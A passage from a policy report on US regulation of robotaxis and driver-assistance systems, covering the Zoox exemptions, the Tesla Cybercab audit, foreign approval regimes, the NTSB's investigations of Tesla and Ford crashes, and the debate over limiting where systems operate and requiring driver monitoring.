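The bill has little momentum. A House subcommittee forwarded it in February 2026 by 12 votes to 11, according to Congress Docket, and in August PolicySoup's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* still listed it in committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which would give NHTSA one year to decide on requests for exemptions from safety standards, cleared the full committee by 48 votes to 1.

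### Zoox and the Cybercab

Exemptions have given NHTSA something close to approval power over one fleet. Amazon's Zoox builds robotaxis without a steering wheel or pedals. In 2022 the company certified that they met federal standards, but NHTSA inspected them and found "multiple noncompliances," according to InsideEVs. In August 2025 the agency granted an exemption that let Zoox operate the vehicles but not charge for rides. The exemption also required Zoox to remove or cover its statements that the vehicles met every standard.

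A commercial exemption followed in July 2026, when NHTSA (2026) excused Zoox from parts of eight standards for two years, including those on brakes, mirrors and windshield wipers. Roy (2026) writes in *Exclusive-Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls* that the company may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year but can't sell them to the public, and that it must report problems such as crashes and inappropriate stops. NHTSA will also issue "Operational Authorizations," which it can update and expand as the driving software matures.

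These authorizations are the closest federal regulation has come to staged approval of driving software. They also address the update problem, because NHTSA can adjust the conditions as it sees how the vehicles behave. But the agency has this power only because the vehicle's equipment does not meet federal standards. It has no equivalent power over Waymo, which uses conventional cars. The exemption also did not guarantee good driving. Quartz (2026) reported that weeks earlier Zoox had recalled the software in all 105 of its vehicles, after one failed to detect heavy smoke and drove into an active fire scene in Las Vegas.

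Tesla instead certified that its Cybercab, which also lacks a permanently attached steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, met all applicable standards. It began commercial service with the car in Austin on September 3, 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), investigators will consider how much Tesla relied on a judgment that some standards do not apply to the car.

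One standard requires a foot control to activate the brakes. NHTSA has proposed dropping this requirement for vehicles that humans will never drive, but Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reported that the existing standards apply until the agency finishes revising them. NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests for information, to be answered under oath. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, found that Tesla's public reply was one sentence declaring the entire file confidential.

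NHTSA can read the full answers, but outsiders cannot yet judge whether Tesla's reasoning is sound. If manufacturers can decide for themselves that a standard does not apply, they have little reason to seek an exemption and accept the conditions that Zoox accepted.

The audit covers the Cybercab's equipment and Tesla's paperwork, not how well the car drives. Separately, through the defect system, NHTSA began reviewing a petition in October that alleges Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The petition includes three video links as support. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes, and the agency has not yet decided whether to investigate.

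### Approval in other countries

The European Union has had an approval procedure for fully automated vehicles since 2022. A manufacturer submits documents on its system's design and safety management, a technical service audits them and tests the vehicle on tracks and roads, and a national authority decides whether to approve it. The manufacturer must then report on how the vehicles perform in service, and must return to the authority if an update affects anything the authority approved. The EU initially allowed no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. This limited the harm a wrong decision could do, but it also limited how much anyone could learn from the vehicles' use.

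Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a similar system. The government will authorize vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally, and it must aim for them to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company will remain responsible for each authorized vehicle's driving, and regulators will be able to suspend or withdraw the authorization. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

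In June 2026 a United Nations working party approved a global regulation on automated driving, with support from the United States, China, the EU, Japan, Canada and the UK. It combines a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management, physical tests and monitoring in service. Countries that rely on self-certification can also adopt it, so it does not require pre-market approval everywhere. Covington says it has no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA writes its own rule, which would be a long and uncertain process.

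None of these systems has yet produced crash data that could show whether approval makes robotaxis safer. Smith says European roads are far safer than American ones, partly because new cars there must meet many safety requirements that don't apply in the US. The comparison is evidence for stricter vehicle standards, but it is based on human-driven cars and doesn't isolate the effect of approving vehicles before sale.

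## Should the law limit where driver assistance works and require it to watch the driver?

Driver assistance depends on a human to supervise it, and that supervision can fail in two ways. A driver can use the system on a road its makers did not design it for, such as one with cross traffic. Or the system can perform so well for so long that the driver stops watching the road. The NTSB has investigated fatal crashes of both kinds and wants NHTSA to require technical safeguards against each. NHTSA has so far relied on research, voluntary guidance and its power to act on defects.

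### The Tesla crashes

On May 7, 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S that was traveling on Autopilot at 74 mph. The highway had a 65 mph limit and ordinary intersections. The driver did not react, and the car's automatic emergency braking did not activate. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. Autopilot monitored the driver's attention by sensing force on the steering wheel. It was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected force on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

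NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) gives the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention from relying too much on automation. It adds that Autopilot's design let him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla warned against. The NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to limit their systems to the conditions they were designed for, and to find better ways of sensing whether drivers were engaged. It asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that carmakers had built in the limits on operating conditions.

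A very similar crash followed in Delray Beach, Florida, on March 1, 2019. Claims Journal (2019) reported that the driver of a Model 3 engaged Autopilot about 10 seconds before hitting a semitrailer at about 68 mph in a 55 mph zone. Neither he nor the car took evasive action, and he died. The NTSB again cited the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on automation. This time it also found that Tesla's failure to limit where Autopilot worked and NHTSA's failure to develop the method the NTSB had requested in 2017 contributed to the crash. Because Autopilot was on for only about 10 seconds, even a strict attention monitor would have had little time to help, whereas a system that could not be engaged on that road would have left the driver steering for himself.

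On March 23, 2018, a Model X on Autopilot was traveling along US 101, a freeway in Mountain View, California, when it steered out of its lane into the paved triangle before a left exit. It hit the end of a concrete barrier, where an earlier crash had wrecked the protective cushion, at about 71 mph, and the driver died. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* gives the probable cause as the system's limitations together with the driver's overreliance on Autopilot and his distraction, probably by a game on his phone. It lists Tesla's ineffective driver monitoring as a contributing factor. A ban on using Autopilot where traffic can cross would not have prevented this crash, because it happened on a freeway. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop driver monitoring standards with SAE International, require makers to meet them, and evaluate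 whether Autopilot had a safety defect.

### The Ford crashes

Ford's BlueCruise already had versions of both safeguards when two Mustang Mach-Es crashed in early 2024. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) explains how the safeguards worked.

BlueCruise compares the car's position with a detailed map and allows hands-free driving only on approved highways with entrance and exit ramps. Availability also depends on lane width and the sharpness of curves. A forward camera must detect lane markings on both sides, and the hands-free mode works only up to 80 mph. However, the location limit doesn't cover BlueCruise's other mode, which requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and works on most roads with suitable lane markings, at up to 113 mph.

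A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. It starts a warning sequence after the driver looks away from the road for five continuous seconds.

On February 24, 2024, a Ford Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, hit a Honda that had stopped in the center lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio. The Ford was going almost 75 mph in a 70 mph zone, and the Honda's driver died. In the five seconds before the crash, the Ford driver glanced at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds each and one second in total. Each glance reset the warning timer. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the Ford driver's distraction, likely by the navigation system, due to overreliance on BlueCruise.

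Eight days later, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stopped cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, killing both their drivers. It was 3:16 a.m., and the Ford was doing about 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's impairment from alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to distraction, likely by a phone. The monitoring system had recorded her as looking toward the windshield. Investigators had a man in the same model hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel and look straight at it, and the system classified his gaze as on the road every time.

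Neither Ford braked for the stopped cars. Ford had designed the adaptive cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow for vehicles its sensors had never detected moving. The company feared that signs and bridges would trigger false braking. Emergency braking was also unlikely to work at those speeds at night. An attentive driver was therefore the main protection, even on roads Ford had approved.

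The NTSB asked Ford to improve its driver monitoring, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, and allow less speeding. Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations, and NHTSA said it would review them and had three BlueCruise investigations pending, according to the reporter David Shepardson.

### Where the recommendations stand

The NTSB's page *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, updated in April 2026, lists most of the recommendations as open. The table combines information from that page with the ratings in the NTSB's letters and its Ford report.

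| Recommendation | Addressed to | Year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify that makers limit systems to the conditions they were designed for | NHTSA | 2017 | Open; NTSB rated the response unacceptable in 2021 |
| Build in those limits | Tesla and five other makers | 2017 | Open, acceptable |
| Sense driver engagement more effectively | The same six makers | 2017 | Open; acceptable for five, unacceptable for one |
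| Evaluate Autopilot for safety defects | NHTSA | 2020 | Open, acceptable |
| Develop and require driver-monitoring standards | NHTSA | 2020 | Closed in 2026 and replaced by the next item |
| Require monitoring that detects repeated short glances and phone use | NHTSA | 2026 | Open, awaiting response |
| Require cars to record how driver assistance was operating | NHTSA | 2026, replacing requests from 2017 | Open, unacceptable |
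| Issue guidelines for designing driver assistance | Department of Transportation | 2026 | Open |

Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate* reported in 2021 that Tesla had not officially responded to the 2017 recommendations, though the other five makers had. Tesla did tell the NTSB that design limits do not apply to driver assistance because the driver decides where using it is acceptable.

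### NHTSA's case against a location rule

NHTSA (2018) told the NTSB that it had "no current plans to develop a specific method" of verifying location limits. It pointed to its voluntary guidance, written mainly for automated driving systems, and said it would use its enforcement authority if it found a safety-related trend. NHTSA (2020) called this goal "complex, resource-intensive, potentially impractical, and unlikely to result in changes in available technologies."

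Part of this argument is persuasive. The conditions a system is designed for include speed, weather, light and traffic as well as the type of road. Systems also differ between makers and change with software updates. Since standards must be objective, NHTSA could not easily write one test that covered every condition for every system.

But NHTSA could start with a rule on road type and leave weather for later. Both Florida crashes happened on roads that other traffic could cross, and Ford's software shows that a car can check for this with a map. Even then, somebody would have to keep the maps current. In Philadelphia, Ford's map still showed a 55 mph limit where the posted work-zone limit was 45, so a speed rule would also have to require the car to read signs.

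NHTSA also noted that if a system works only on mapped roads, testers cannot switch it on at a test track. Makers could probably solve this by supplying a test mode. Ford did something similar for the NTSB when it simulated activation of its driver monitoring in a parked car and let investigators watch the results live.

NHTSA's remaining argument was that drivers must stay fully engaged, and that the agency could use its defect power if a system created an unreasonable risk. NTSB (2021) called this approach "misguided because it relies on waiting for problems to occur." The history of Autopilot supports the criticism. In June 2020 NHTSA wrote that it had not determined that a defect investigation was warranted. It opened one in August 2021. Tesla's recall came in December 2023, more than six years after the NTSB's first recommendations, and its remedy did not confine Autosteer to highways.

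Regulating through defects also depends on someone noticing them. Ford learned about one of its 2024 crashes from a message board and about the other from an NTSB inquiry, days or weeks afterward. Its cars did not notify the company when their airbags deployed. The NTSB therefore concluded that NHTSA's database probably misses some driver-assistance crashes, and it asked NHTSA to require that cars automatically notify their makers of crashes.

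In an April 2024 letter, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts took up the NTSB's argument and urged NHTSA to "proactively pair recalls with new safety regulations" that confine driving systems to their operational design domains (Office of Senator Markey, 2024). Markey has since proposed such limits in the Stay in Your Lane Act, which Congress has not passed. Wansley also objects to drivers using Autopilot on roads with cross traffic.

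The main drawback of limiting where driver assistance works is that drivers would lose it on some roads where it might help them. Tesla told Consumer Reports that drivers using Autopilot were safer than those driving without assistance, but that comparison is hard to interpret if people use Autopilot mostly on easy stretches of highway. The NTSB's investigations can't settle whether driver assistance makes driving safer, because they explain individual crashes and don't measure how often the technology prevents them. They give good reason to block a system where its own maker says it should not be used, but less reason to impose stricter limits.

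### Can a rule measure attention?

A steering-wheel sensor measures the small turning force a driver's hands apply, but it can't tell where the driver is looking. In 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a stopped fire truck in Culver City, California, and the driver told the NTSB he didn't see the truck until after the crash. Jake Fisher of Consumer Reports said that checking for a hand on the wheel "isn't sufficient." Some drivers also defeat the sensor by hanging a weight on the wheel.

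A camera gives more direct evidence of attention, but it relies on gaze, and a driver can stare at the road while daydreaming or drunk. A camera test also can't rule out that a driver will see a hazard and fail to act because they expect the car to respond, as happened in research the NTSB cites.

A rule could still set objective limits on how long a driver can look away, as Euro NCAP, Europe's program for rating new cars, does. To earn its top ratings, a car must detect when the driver looks away for more than three seconds, or glances away repeatedly for a total of 10 seconds within any 30. Only looking at the road for two seconds resets the count. Phone use also counts, even if the driver holds the phone at the top of the steering wheel.

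The San Antonio driver looked away for an estimated 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. A car that met the European criteria would probably have warned him about his accumulated glances, unless he had looked up for two full seconds. That warning might not have saved the Honda's driver, because BlueCruise had already alerted the San Antonio driver twice in those 30 seconds, and each time he went back to looking at the screen. The Philadelphia driver had received an alert 26 seconds before her crash. The NTSB's 2026 recommendation sets minimum requirements for detection and alerts, but it does not cover what a car should do when a driver keeps ignoring the alerts. One option is a lockout, which stops the driver from using the system for a while.

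Studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, suggest that it is hard to keep drivers attentive with alerts. In one survey summarized by the NTSB, owners of cars from three makers said they were more likely to do other things while using driver assistance than while driving manually, and that they thought it was safer to do so. The share who were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving ranged from 12 percent for one maker to 52 percent for another. These are self-reports, but observations of real driving are consistent with them. Drivers did more unrelated tasks with one maker's later system, which could steer for longer, than with its earlier one. In another study, drivers using a system that requires hands on the wheel got an initial hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average.

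Such frequent warnings could annoy people into switching the system off. Drivers who turn off driver assistance altogether have to steer again, which at least gives them a reason to watch the road. It is worse if they disable a safeguard and keep the automation, as Ford allowed drivers to do with emergency braking. A rule could prevent this by making driver assistance unavailable whenever monitoring or emergency braking is off.

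Makers can also design the steering to keep drivers engaged. Some systems stay on when the driver steers within the lane, and they center the car less precisely. The NTSB cites research that this improves engagement, though only in systems that require hands on the wheel.

### Rules in Europe and research in the United States

The European Union has required distraction warnings in new car models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The warning system must monitor the driver's gaze during both manual driving and driver assistance. European countries also apply a separate UN regulation on driver assistance that took effect in 2024. It requires makers to obtain approval before sale, so Tesla cannot certify its own supervised system there. The distraction rule has applied to all new cars too briefly to show whether it reduces crashes.

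European practice weakens the argument that nobody can test attention objectively, but agreeing on a good test is harder than writing one. In 2024, the IIHS rated 11 of 14 driver-assistance systems poor at guarding against misuse. The IIHS and Consumer Reports reached different verdicts on some of the same vehicles, though both rated BlueCruise well compared with its rivals. Neither tested how adaptive cruise control responds to a stationary car, which Euro NCAP has tested since 2024.

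NHTSA no longer says it lacks expertise. In July 2025 its staff told the NTSB that SAE International had shown little interest in writing driver-monitoring standards and that NHTSA could develop them on its own. Even so, NTSB member Thomas Chapman accused NHTSA of a "lack of leadership" on driver assistance, as Shepardson reported in 2026.

The agency is still gathering evidence. In April 2026, NHTSA (2026) announced that it would seek clearance for an experiment on how drivers interact with driver assistance that monitors them. National Law Review's *NHTSA Initiates the Process for a Contextual Driver Monitoring System Study* (2026) describes a second project, to build and test a prototype that combines data about the driver and conditions outside the car. NHTSA also wants to know whether drivers will accept it.
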